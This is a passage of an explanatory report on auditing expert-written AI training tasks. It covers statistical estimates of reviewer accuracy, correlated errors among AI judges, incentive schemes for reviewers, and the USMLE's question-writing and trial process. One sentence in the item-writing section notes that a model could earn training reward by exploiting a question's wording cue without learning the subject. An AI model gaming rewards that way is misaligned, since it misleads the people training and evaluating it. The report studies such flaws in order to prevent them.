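A hundred tasks are too few to rank reviewers reliably. The 95% confidence interval for reviewer 1's accuracy runs from about 87% upwards, and reviewer 2's runs from about 75% to 94%, so they overlap. Estimating reviewer 1's accuracy to within three percentage points would take roughly 1,000 shared tasks.

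Joglekar and colleagues tested their intervals on people who compared sports photographs, answered questions about images, or graded other students' work in an online course. They repeatedly picked three people at random and checked whether each person's actual error rate fell inside the estimated interval. The assumptions did not hold exactly, since everyone made more mistakes on the hard tasks, but the intervals for the two image sets contained the true error rate at least as often as they should have. The intervals for the course were slightly off, but only at confidence levels below 70%. The test on image questions is less convincing than the others because the researchers took the majority answer as the truth.

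### When reviewers share a misconception

The method fails badly if two reviewers make the same mistakes for the same reason. Suppose reviewers 2 and 3 are pharmacists who both learned the wrong one-hour rule about ampoules that appeared in Humanity's Last Exam. Each is right on 80% of tasks. Their shared misconception makes them both wrong on one task in ten, and on the rest they err independently. Reviewer 1, who trained elsewhere, is right on 90%.

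Reviewer 1 agrees with each pharmacist on 74% of tasks, and the pharmacists agree with each other on about 82%, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. The formula then gives reviewer 1 an accuracy of about 80% and the pharmacists about 90%, the reverse of their true accuracies. A vendor that dismissed its lowest-scoring reviewer would lose its most accurate one, and a vote weighted by these estimates would give the pharmacists' mistakes more weight.

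Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. The method underestimated the error rates of observers who made the same mistakes and overestimated those of independent observers. It also usually overestimated the frequency of diseases that affect fewer than half of patients. The worst case was a rare disease with many false positives. Reviewing a good batch of tasks is similar, because flaws are rare and nervous reviewers flag sound work.

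Language models used as reviewers have this problem to a serious degree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 study of nine AI judges, estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. If the judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number of judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. Adding more judges of the same kind would help very little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

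*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A vendor therefore cannot assume that another company's model gives an independent opinion. Two doctors from different countries may well be more independent than two models, but neither study measured that.

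The anaesthetist who rated each form three times raises a smaller version of the same problem. The 1979 model treats the three ratings as independent evidence, although someone who misjudges a form once may misjudge it the same way a month later. *BayesPath* (2026), a system in which a model examines microscope slides, uses a partial remedy. The model labels each slide once per view, and the calculation uses each label's share of the votes instead of the number of votes, so repeated looks at one slide count as a single vote. Its version of Dawid and Skene's method identified the model's main errors, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without any true labels. This worked because the other slides and the model's initial impression of each slide supplied some independent evidence.

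### One to three reviews per task

Most expert-written tasks get few reviews. Humanity's Last Exam used one to three in its first round, and HealthBench mostly used two. If every task gets a single review, the method can't estimate reviewers' accuracy because there is no agreement to analyse.

Two reviewers who always work together are not enough either. Agreement of 82% could mean that both are right 90% of the time, or that one is perfect and the other is right 82% of the time. Walter made this point about medical observers and used three radiologists to show that three independent observers are enough. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) prove that estimating accuracy requires at least three reviewers who do better or worse than guessing, and that reviewers must be right more often than wrong on average. The second condition is needed because a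 group that was always right and a group that was always wrong would produce identical patterns of agreement.

However, the three reviewers need not all judge the same task. The formula uses only the agreement between each pair, so a vendor could rotate the pairs and pay for just two reviews per task. Suppose 30 reviewers share 3,000 tasks, with two reviews each. If the vendor pairs people at random, there are 435 possible pairs and each shares about seven tasks, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If it divides the reviewers into ten groups of three, each pair within a group shares 100 tasks. The drawback is that nobody outside the group would notice a mistake that all three members make. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) gives a more flexible method that combines estimates from many groups of three and works when reviewers have not all done the same tasks.

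Sparse data are a bigger problem for full error matrices. On a four-point scale, each reviewer's matrix contains 12 separate numbers, and 40 ratings are too few to estimate them reliably. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) identifies overfitting as a weakness of the original model and reduces it by letting reviewers share parts of a matrix. Hierarchical versions similarly assume that a new reviewer resembles the average one until their own ratings show otherwise. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, compares six such models, and Pullin and colleagues report that the hierarchical version generally predicted better than the original.

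When each reviewer judges many items, the method beats a majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators of varying quality and 1,500 items, with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. Real reviewers would probably produce a smaller gain, because the simulated annotators erred independently and cast an average of at least 375 votes each. A simple trust score that rises whenever an annotator agrees with the consensus did poorly in the same study, because expert and mediocre annotators both drifted to its maximum.

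### Difficulty, spammers and severity

The original model unrealistically gives a reviewer the same chance of error on every task of a given kind. In 2009 Jacob Whitehill and colleagues proposed GLAD, which adds a difficulty for each task. The chance that a reviewer is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the reviewer's ability and β is larger for easier tasks. A reviewer with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 62% of the time when β = 0.25. This accounts for some correlated errors, since everyone does worse on hard tasks.

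GLAD doesn't solve the pharmacists' problem, though. As a task gets harder, a competent reviewer's accuracy falls towards 50% but never below it, so the model can't represent a question that most experts get wrong. It also assumes that reviewers miss flaws as often as they raise false alarms, whereas Dawid and Skene's matrices can represent a reviewer who misses many flaws but rarely flags a sound task. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests trying GLAD or Dawid and Skene's model on a panel of language models when the panel's kappa is below 0.4. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds parameters for how sharply an item separates good raters from poor ones and how easily someone could guess the answer.

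MACE, published by Dirk Hovy and colleagues in 2013, models reviewers who don't really try. For each item, a reviewer either gives the true answer or "spams", answering from a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always approving. The model estimates how often each reviewer spams and which answers they give when they do. Dawid and Skene's matrix can also represent a spammer, as a reviewer whose rows are all identical, and step 4 then gives that person's verdicts no weight. On a four-point scale, MACE needs only four numbers per reviewer, compared with 12 for Dawid and Skene's matrix, so it is more practical when reviews are few. It is less suited to honest specialists with a consistent bias.

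John Michael Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, developed for marking by judges, accounts for how strict each judge is. It sets the logarithm of the odds of a judge giving one score rather than the score one point lower equal to the ability behind the work, minus the criterion's difficulty, the judge's severity and a threshold for that step of the scale. If an average judge passes a piece of work half the time, a judge who is one unit more severe passes it 27% of the time. A vendor could use the model to correct the scores of writers who happened to draw strict reviewers. It would have helped little in HealthBench, where individual strictness hardly affected the verdicts.

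### Planted tasks

A vendor can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding tasks with known answers among a reviewer's ordinary work. The reviewer's errors on these tasks measure accuracy directly, even if colleagues make the same mistakes. OpenAI used a similar idea in its entry test for the developers who reviewed SWE-bench. Unlike an entry test, hidden tasks measure how reviewers work when they don't know anyone is checking.

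It is hard to find expert tasks whose answers are certainly right, and if a planted answer key is wrong, the vendor penalises the reviewers who notice. A safer method is to take a task that several experts have solved independently and add an error, for instance by changing the pharmacist's answer from 4 to 0.4, so that the vendor knows the flaw is there. But planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones, which the task's writer overlooked, so a reviewer's score on planted tasks may overstate their accuracy.

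Measuring each person this way is also expensive. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes per task at $100 an hour, testing them on 20 tasks with planted flaws costs $500. A reviewer who catches 16 of the 20 flaws could have a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%. The vendor has to replace planted tasks regularly because reviewers may tell one another about them.

A cheaper approach is to use a few known answers to stabilize the statistical model, as Carpenter (2011) did in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*. Recent work does this with both people and models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to sort programmers' comments about AI into categories. Error rates cannot be estimated from two raters' labels alone, so the study started the algorithm from 400 labels that people had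 assigned. *VGGSounder* (2025), which checked labels for video and sound, held the answers fixed for a trusted subset with five annotations each.

*VGGSounder* also gave its in-house experts the equivalent of 50 correct labels in advance, whereas Pullin and colleagues assume eight ratings, 60% of them correct. Assuming 50 correct labels is a reasonable shortcut for a team that knows its experts, but a vendor is trying to find out how accurate its experts are.

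*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when only a few known answers are available for a panel of AI judges, using them to adjust how much each judge's verdicts count usually works better than using them to keep only the most accurate judges. This makes sense because even a biased judge provides information once you know the bias. If a reviewer flags nearly everything, for example, their rare approvals are very informative. A vendor should therefore hesitate to dismiss a harsh reviewer if it can adjust for the harshness.

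### Paying for honest reports without a key

Reviewers' pay can also make their reports less honest. GPQA's validators earned a bonus for matching the writer's answer, and paying reviewers to match one another creates a similar problem. Suppose 10% of tasks are flawed and every reviewer judges 80% of tasks correctly. When a reviewer finds what looks like a flaw, there is still a 62% chance that a colleague will call the task sound, because flaws are rare and the reviewer may be mistaken. So a reviewer who cared only about the bonus would also call it sound.

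In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution called peer prediction. The vendor turns each reviewer's verdict into a forecast of what a colleague will say, and pays the reviewer according to its accuracy. In this example, a verdict of "flawed" becomes a forecast of a 38% chance that the colleague will flag the task, and "sound" becomes a forecast of 22%. If the payment is one dollar minus the squared error of the forecast, a reviewer who sees a flaw earns an average of 76.3 cents for reporting it and 73.5 cents for hiding it. The honest verdict earns more because it produces the forecast that the reviewer actually believes.

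The difference is too small to motivate careful work. A reviewer who reads nothing and approves everything loses less than a cent per task. To make a $25 check worth doing, the vendor would have to multiply the payments by about 3,400. It could subtract a fixed sum to keep average pay reasonable, but an honest reviewer's pay for an approved task would still vary by about $1,900 depending on a colleague's verdict. If the vendor planted enough flawed tasks to make up half the total, the reward for checking would rise about ninefold.

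Reviewers can also earn more by all approving everything. Their forecasts are then very accurate and each earns 95 cents, compared with an average of 81 cents for being honest. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removed this incentive by adding a penalty. Two reviewers earn a bonus when they agree about the same task and lose the same amount when their verdicts on two different tasks match. People who always approve then earn nothing on balance, while honest reviewers in the example earn 6.5 cents for every dollar of bonus. But the two pharmacists who share the ampoule mistake would still earn bonuses for agreeing on it.

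Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and also answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of a panel call a key wrong when the panel predicted 10%, that answer scores log(30/10), or 1.1, and "the key is right" scores log(70/90), or −0.25. People can expect to score higher by answering honestly, because those who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, and so should expect others to underestimate how common it is.

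Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to choose answers instead of payments, and it can sometimes overcome a shared misconception. In their 2017 example, most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They predict that most others will say yes too, and so do the people who know the right answer, because they know the mistake is common. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the method picks it. A pharmacist who knows the correct ampoule rule may similarly know that many colleagues have learned the wrong one.

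Prelec's original proof assumes a very large group. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version that works for yes-or-no questions with as few as three people, but predictions from two or three reviewers give little evidence of which answers are surprisingly common. A vendor would do better to save the method for disputed answer keys and ask ten or more specialists about each one.

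## Medical licensing examinations: how professional test makers write and try out questions

Statistical models of reviewers' accuracy use only the reviewers' verdicts on tasks, but examination boards can also collect evidence from real candidates by trying out a new question before it counts towards anyone's result. Every question in the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) goes through such a trial, according to USMLE (2021). Doctors with an M.D. degree must pass all three parts of the USMLE, called Steps, before a state lets them practise without supervision. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) run the exam, which consists mostly of multiple-choice questions.

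*Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) gives the fullest description of how a question gets into the examination. NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) outlines the same main stages, so the process has probably changed little.

### Writing a question

Staff first look for topics on which the USMLE has few questions, then ask volunteers to fill the gaps. The volunteers are practising doctors and medical school teachers. Over 350 health professionals a year serve on NBME's committees, according to NBME's *Item Co-Creation*. New question writers attend a workshop, which takes two days according to NBME's *Test Committees*. Each then drafts about 50 questions a year at home, in their own field. They receive a small honorarium and some continuing education credit. Committee members say the real rewards are meeting colleagues and giving something back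 to medicine. A vendor of training tasks could hardly rely on those motives.

NBME recommends a template in which a question opens with a short case, followed by one direct question and then the options. The case gives the patient's age and sex, then the history, the examination findings and the test results. NBME's item-writing guide (2021) gives the example of a 58-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure whose knee has been painful for three days. Fluid from the joint contains crystals typical of pseudogout, a form of arthritis, and no bacteria. The question asks for the most appropriate drug, and the correct answer, called the key, is ibuprofen. The four wrong options, called distractors, are also drugs.

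A writer can check a draft by covering the options and trying to answer the question. The knee question mostly passes this test. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails it, because nobody can answer without reading the options, which are unrelated statements about inheritance, sex and treatment. A specialist could still reasonably choose one of the knee question's distractors, betamethasone, because it is a steroid and doctors often treat pseudogout by injecting a steroid into the joint.

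NBME also warns against flaws that make a question harder for irrelevant reasons, such as vague words like "usually", and flaws that help people who are good at taking tests. In an example of the second kind, candidates must choose which form of a local anaesthetic works best and from which side of the nerve membrane. The right option shares the most wording with the others, so a candidate can find it by counting words. A model could earn the reward in training the same way, without learning anything about anaesthetics.

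*A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) lists 31 guidelines drawn from 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews, including many of these rules. They include avoiding trick questions and matters of opinion, and making sure that only one option is right. The oganesson question in Humanity's Last Exam seems to break the rule against trick questions. But agreement among textbooks is weaker evidence than an experiment, and some of the guidelines are matters of taste, such as listing the options vertically or allowing humour if it suits the teacher.

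### Editing and committee review

A staff editor checks that each draft is complete, corrects its style and looks for technical flaws. The author then receives the edited version alongside the original and must confirm the answer again. If the editor and author can't agree on the wording, the committee sees both versions.

The committee then meets for three days. Members receive the draft in advance, and each author reads their questions aloud. The committee accepts, rewrites or deletes each one, and it usually accepts at least 90%. An editor and a proofreader check the accepted questions again.

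The 2009 article gives no cost per question, but its figures allow a rough estimate. More than 300 people served on about 40 committees, or roughly eight on each. If eight members each brought 50 questions to a three-day meeting, they would have under four minutes per question. That adds up to about half an hour of expert time across the eight members, or about $50 at $100 an hour. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam also had only a few minutes per question, but they worked alone and did not have to check the answer. Committee members can question the author directly, and the author has already confirmed the answer twice.

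The article doesn't describe committee members answering a question before they see the answer key. The committee could therefore accept a plausible wrong answer, as mathematicians who read FrontierMath's solutions apparently did. Candidates later answer the question without seeing the key.

### The trial on candidates

The USMLE mixes new, unscored questions into real examinations. Candidates don't know which questions are unscored, so they have good reason to try hard on all of them. At least 200 people answer each new question. If each spends a minute and a half on it, that adds up to at least five hours of candidates' time, and the candidates pay a fee to sit the examination.

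NBME calculates two main figures from the answers. Difficulty is the share of candidates who choose the keyed answer, so a high figure means an easy question. Discrimination measures how closely success on the question is related to success on the whole test. The simplest version is the share of the strongest group who choose the keyed answer minus the share of the weakest group who do. If 20% of the strongest fifth and 45% of the weakest fifth choose it, discrimination is 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25. With 200 candidates, that is 8 of the 40 strongest against 18 of the 40 weakest. The margin of error is about ±0.20, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and someone should check the key.

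NBME itself correlates candidates' results on a question with their total scores. The correlation runs from −1 to +1 and includes all candidates, not just the highest and lowest scorers. The table shows how many candidates chose the keyed answer in four of the guide's examples.

| Example | Top quarter | Bottom quarter | Everyone | Top minus bottom | Correlation in the guide | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
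| 1 | 1% | 6% | 2% | −0.05 | −0.21 | wrong key |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 74% | +0.30 | +0.33 | sound |
| 3 | 50% | 21% | 34% | +0.29 | +0.30 | hard, or two right answers |
| 5 | 40% | 26% | 31% | +0.14 | −0.09 | probably two right answers |

In example 1, 91% of the top quarter of examinees chose option C, but the answer key listed B. Changing the key to C raises the share of correct answers from 2% to 76%. The pharmacist's dosing question would produce a similar pattern if its options included both 0.4 and 4.

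The minus sign in the last row is probably a small error that survived review of the question-writing manual's sixth edition. In that row, 40% of the top quarter, 26% of the bottom quarter and 31% of everyone chose the keyed answer, which means 29% of the middle half did. Success therefore rises with ability, which implies a correlation of about +0.1. The question still needs checking, because more of the top quarter chose another option than chose the key.

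To be considered for scoring, a question generally needs a positive correlation and between 30% and 97% of candidates to get it right. The lower limit is well chosen because if 200 candidates all guessed among five options, about 20% would be right, and the chance of more than 30% being right would be less than one in a thousand. The rule is almost the opposite of a model-failure filter. A question that nearly everyone gets wrong would have qualified for Humanity's Last Exam, but the USMLE's committees would not consider it for scoring.

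Some flawed questions stay within the limits. Suppose half of the strongest candidates chose ibuprofen for the painful knee and 44% chose betamethasone, as in example 3. The question would pass both tests, and only someone who checked how many candidates chose each option would see that it might have two right answers. A question based on a mistake that most doctors share, such as the one-hour rule about ampoules, could even have excellent statistics, because the best students would have learned the mistake most thoroughly.

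### Approval, use and retirement

A second committee reads every question that meets the limits, together with its statistics. The committee can approve the question for scoring, return it to its writers for major changes, or delete it. It can also make small changes, but the question then has to go through another trial. This is sensible, since rewording can create a new ambiguity. The article doesn't report how many questions fail the trial, so readers can't calculate an error rate for the writers from it.

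Another committee checks that each version of the examination has a suitable balance of topics. Approval lasts three years, after which the second committee reviews the question again and either renews or withdraws it. The committee would have to withdraw the knee question if doctors stopped treating pseudogout with ibuprofen. NBME also advises teachers to watch for large changes in a question's statistics, which can mean that candidates have seen the question before, that its medical content is out of date, or that schools have stopped teaching the topic.

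These stages follow the profession's general rules. The main American reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other professional bodies. *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) turns it and three other codes into a list for licensing tests. Test makers should record the qualifications of their writers and reviewers, and try out questions on people like the intended candidates, under the conditions of the real test. Cizek and colleagues warn that a test can meet every point on the list and still be poor.

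### What the process buys

Teachers who write their own examinations usually skip most of these steps, which gives researchers a basis for comparison. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, studied four examinations from the first two years of medical school. Three judges who had not seen the results checked 219 questions against the 31 guidelines. Of these questions, 100 (46%) broke at least one guideline, and the share ranged from 36% to 65% across the examinations. Most of the flawed questions were negatively worded or had no clear focus, such as one that began "It is correct that:".

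Other studies have found different shares of flawed questions. In *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?*, 55.8% of questions in a group of medical examinations were flawed. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, the share was 71.2% for a veterinary course. *The Prevalence of Item Construction Flaws in Medical School Examinations* (2018) found flaws in only about one in five questions at a large medical school. Its two experts looked for eight types of flaw, and checking for more types usually turns up more flawed questions.

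None of these percentages is comparable with those from audits of AI test sets, because a badly worded question can still have the correct answer marked. The share of questions that teachers dropped from scoring is a closer match. In Downing's four examinations, teachers dropped 11 questions, about 5% of the total, after finding problems such as ambiguous content.

Poor wording can still change who passes. Downing scored each student separately on the flawed questions and on the sound ones. Of 749 results, 102 were a pass on the sound questions and a fail on the flawed ones, and 30 were the reverse. If the flaws had added only random error, the two groups would have been about the same size. The difference of 72, about 10% of all results, is a rough estimate of the harm. Downing himself estimated that as many as 10–15% of the students tested might have wrongly failed because of flawed questions.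 *Faculty development programs improve the quality of Multiple Choice Questions items' writing* misreports this as a share of the students who failed.

The estimate depends heavily on one examination, which accounts for 62 of the 72. There, 85% of students passed on the unflawed questions and 50% on the flawed ones. In another examination, the flawed questions were no harder than the rest. Downing also compared questions on different topics, so some of the flawed ones may have covered harder material. Measurement Research Associates found a similar gap in a simulation based on real results, in which 71% of candidates passed on unflawed questions and 37% on flawed ones. But the simulation used an arbitrary pass mark of 65%, and a different mark could have changed the gap.

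*Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* found that flaws in the wording of a question or its options made questions harder and worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, while other flaws had no effect. Negative wording and "none of the above" accounted for most of the harm. A vendor could therefore get much of the benefit of item-writing rules by teaching its writers only a few of them.

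Training seems to improve questions. For *The Quality of In-house Medical School Examinations* (2002), Ralph Jozefowicz and colleagues collected 555 questions from three American medical schools. Raters scored them from 1, for a flawed question that tested only recall, to 5, for a well-made question that required reasoning about a case. The 92 questions by writers with NBME training averaged 4.24, and the 463 by other teachers averaged 2.03.

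The gap is very large, but training may not explain all of it. Teachers who volunteer for NBME's committees probably cared more about writing questions to begin with. Questions also scored higher if they followed the style that NBME teaches, and Susan Case and David Swanson, who co-wrote the study, also helped write earlier editions of NBME's guide. A better test would be to train a random half of a group of new writers and compare the two halves, which a large vendor such as Mercor could easily do.

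### Models as trial candidates

A vendor can't recruit 200 doctors to try out every task, but it can run many models on each one for much less. If stronger models miss a question more often than weaker ones, an expert should check the key. The audit that used item response theory to check GPQA and other test sets worked on this principle. In the GPQA questions it flagged, as in NBME's first example, the strongest candidates agreed on an option other than the key.

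Discrimination is less useful for the tasks that laboratories now buy, because many are not multiple-choice. A negative index requires some weak candidates to give the keyed answer, and with five options about a fifth of those who guess will do so. But if the keyed answer to a FrontierMath problem is a wrong 12-digit number, no model will guess it. Strong and weak models would all score zero, so the index would also be zero, and the problem would look the same as a sound one that was too hard. The vendor would learn more by checking whether the strongest models agreed on another answer.

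There are also too few models for a reliable trial. For a question with no real discrimination, the measured correlation will usually fall within 0.14 of zero in a trial with 200 candidates, but only within 0.44 with 20 models. With 20 models, the vendor could not tell a good question with a correlation of +0.33 from a useless one. Young, Cummings and St-Onge (2017), in *Ensuring the quality of multiple-choice exams administered to small cohorts*, found similar instability with medical students. They calculated the discrimination of 32 questions separately for 22 groups of 10 to 15 students, and 29 of the questions rated as "poor" in some groups and "excellent" in others.

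Running each model 50 times would show precisely how often that model succeeds, but it would not add candidates. Different models are also less independent than different students. The verdicts of the nine AI judges, for example, were worth about two independent ones. If most models have learned the same mistake about ampoules, a question with the wrong key will look excellent, just as it would with students who had read the same textbook.

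The index also assumes that candidates differ mainly in one general ability. That is reasonable for medical students who have taken similar courses, but models can be much more uneven across subjects. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested 80 models on 1,100 questions in the style of the USMLE and estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination. GPT-5 was the best model in 8 of 11 subjects, but Claude 3 Opus, which ranked 23rd overall, came first in social science and communication. A question in that subject could therefore have a negative index even if its key is correct, because the overall ranking doesn't match how well the models know the subject. Ranking models by their scores within the subject would help, but each ranking would rest on fewer questions.

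A vendor could also use models to measure how much particular flaws matter. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* describes a suitable design, in which doctors wrote 100 pairs of questions with the same content, one with a flaw and one without. Running models on pairs like these would show which flaws change the models' scores. Differences in topic couldn't explain the results, whereas they might in Downing's comparison.

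### What does not transfer

The licensing process is too slow for much of the market in training tasks. The second committee reviews newly tried questions once a year, so a question that just misses a meeting could wait 12 months for approval. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a task that half of the leading models solved during its trial could be too easy by the time a committee approved it. The three-year review would also be far too infrequent, but giving each task an expiry date is still a good idea, especially for tasks that depend on guidelines, laws or software versions.

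Licensing examinations also have a fairly stable syllabus. The first of the six steps in the *Standards* is to decide how people will interpret and use the scores, and the later steps depend on it. The USMLE's purpose is to help a state decide whether someone is fit to practise, so a committee can reject a question as too specialised for a new doctor. A vendor can check whether a contract question is correct, but it can't judge whether a laboratory needs another one if it doesn't know how the laboratory will use its tasks.

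The largest difference is who will answer the questions. The USMLE's writers know roughly what graduating medical students have learned, and aim to write questions that most of them can answer. The trial candidates come from the same population as those whose answers will later count. An expert who writes tasks for an AI laboratory usually has to find something that current models cannot do reliably, and the model that trains on the task may be stronger than any available for a trial. A success rate below 30% is therefore a good reason to reject a licensing question, but for a training task it may be what the buyer asked for. In that case, the vendor has to pay people who can do the task to try it.
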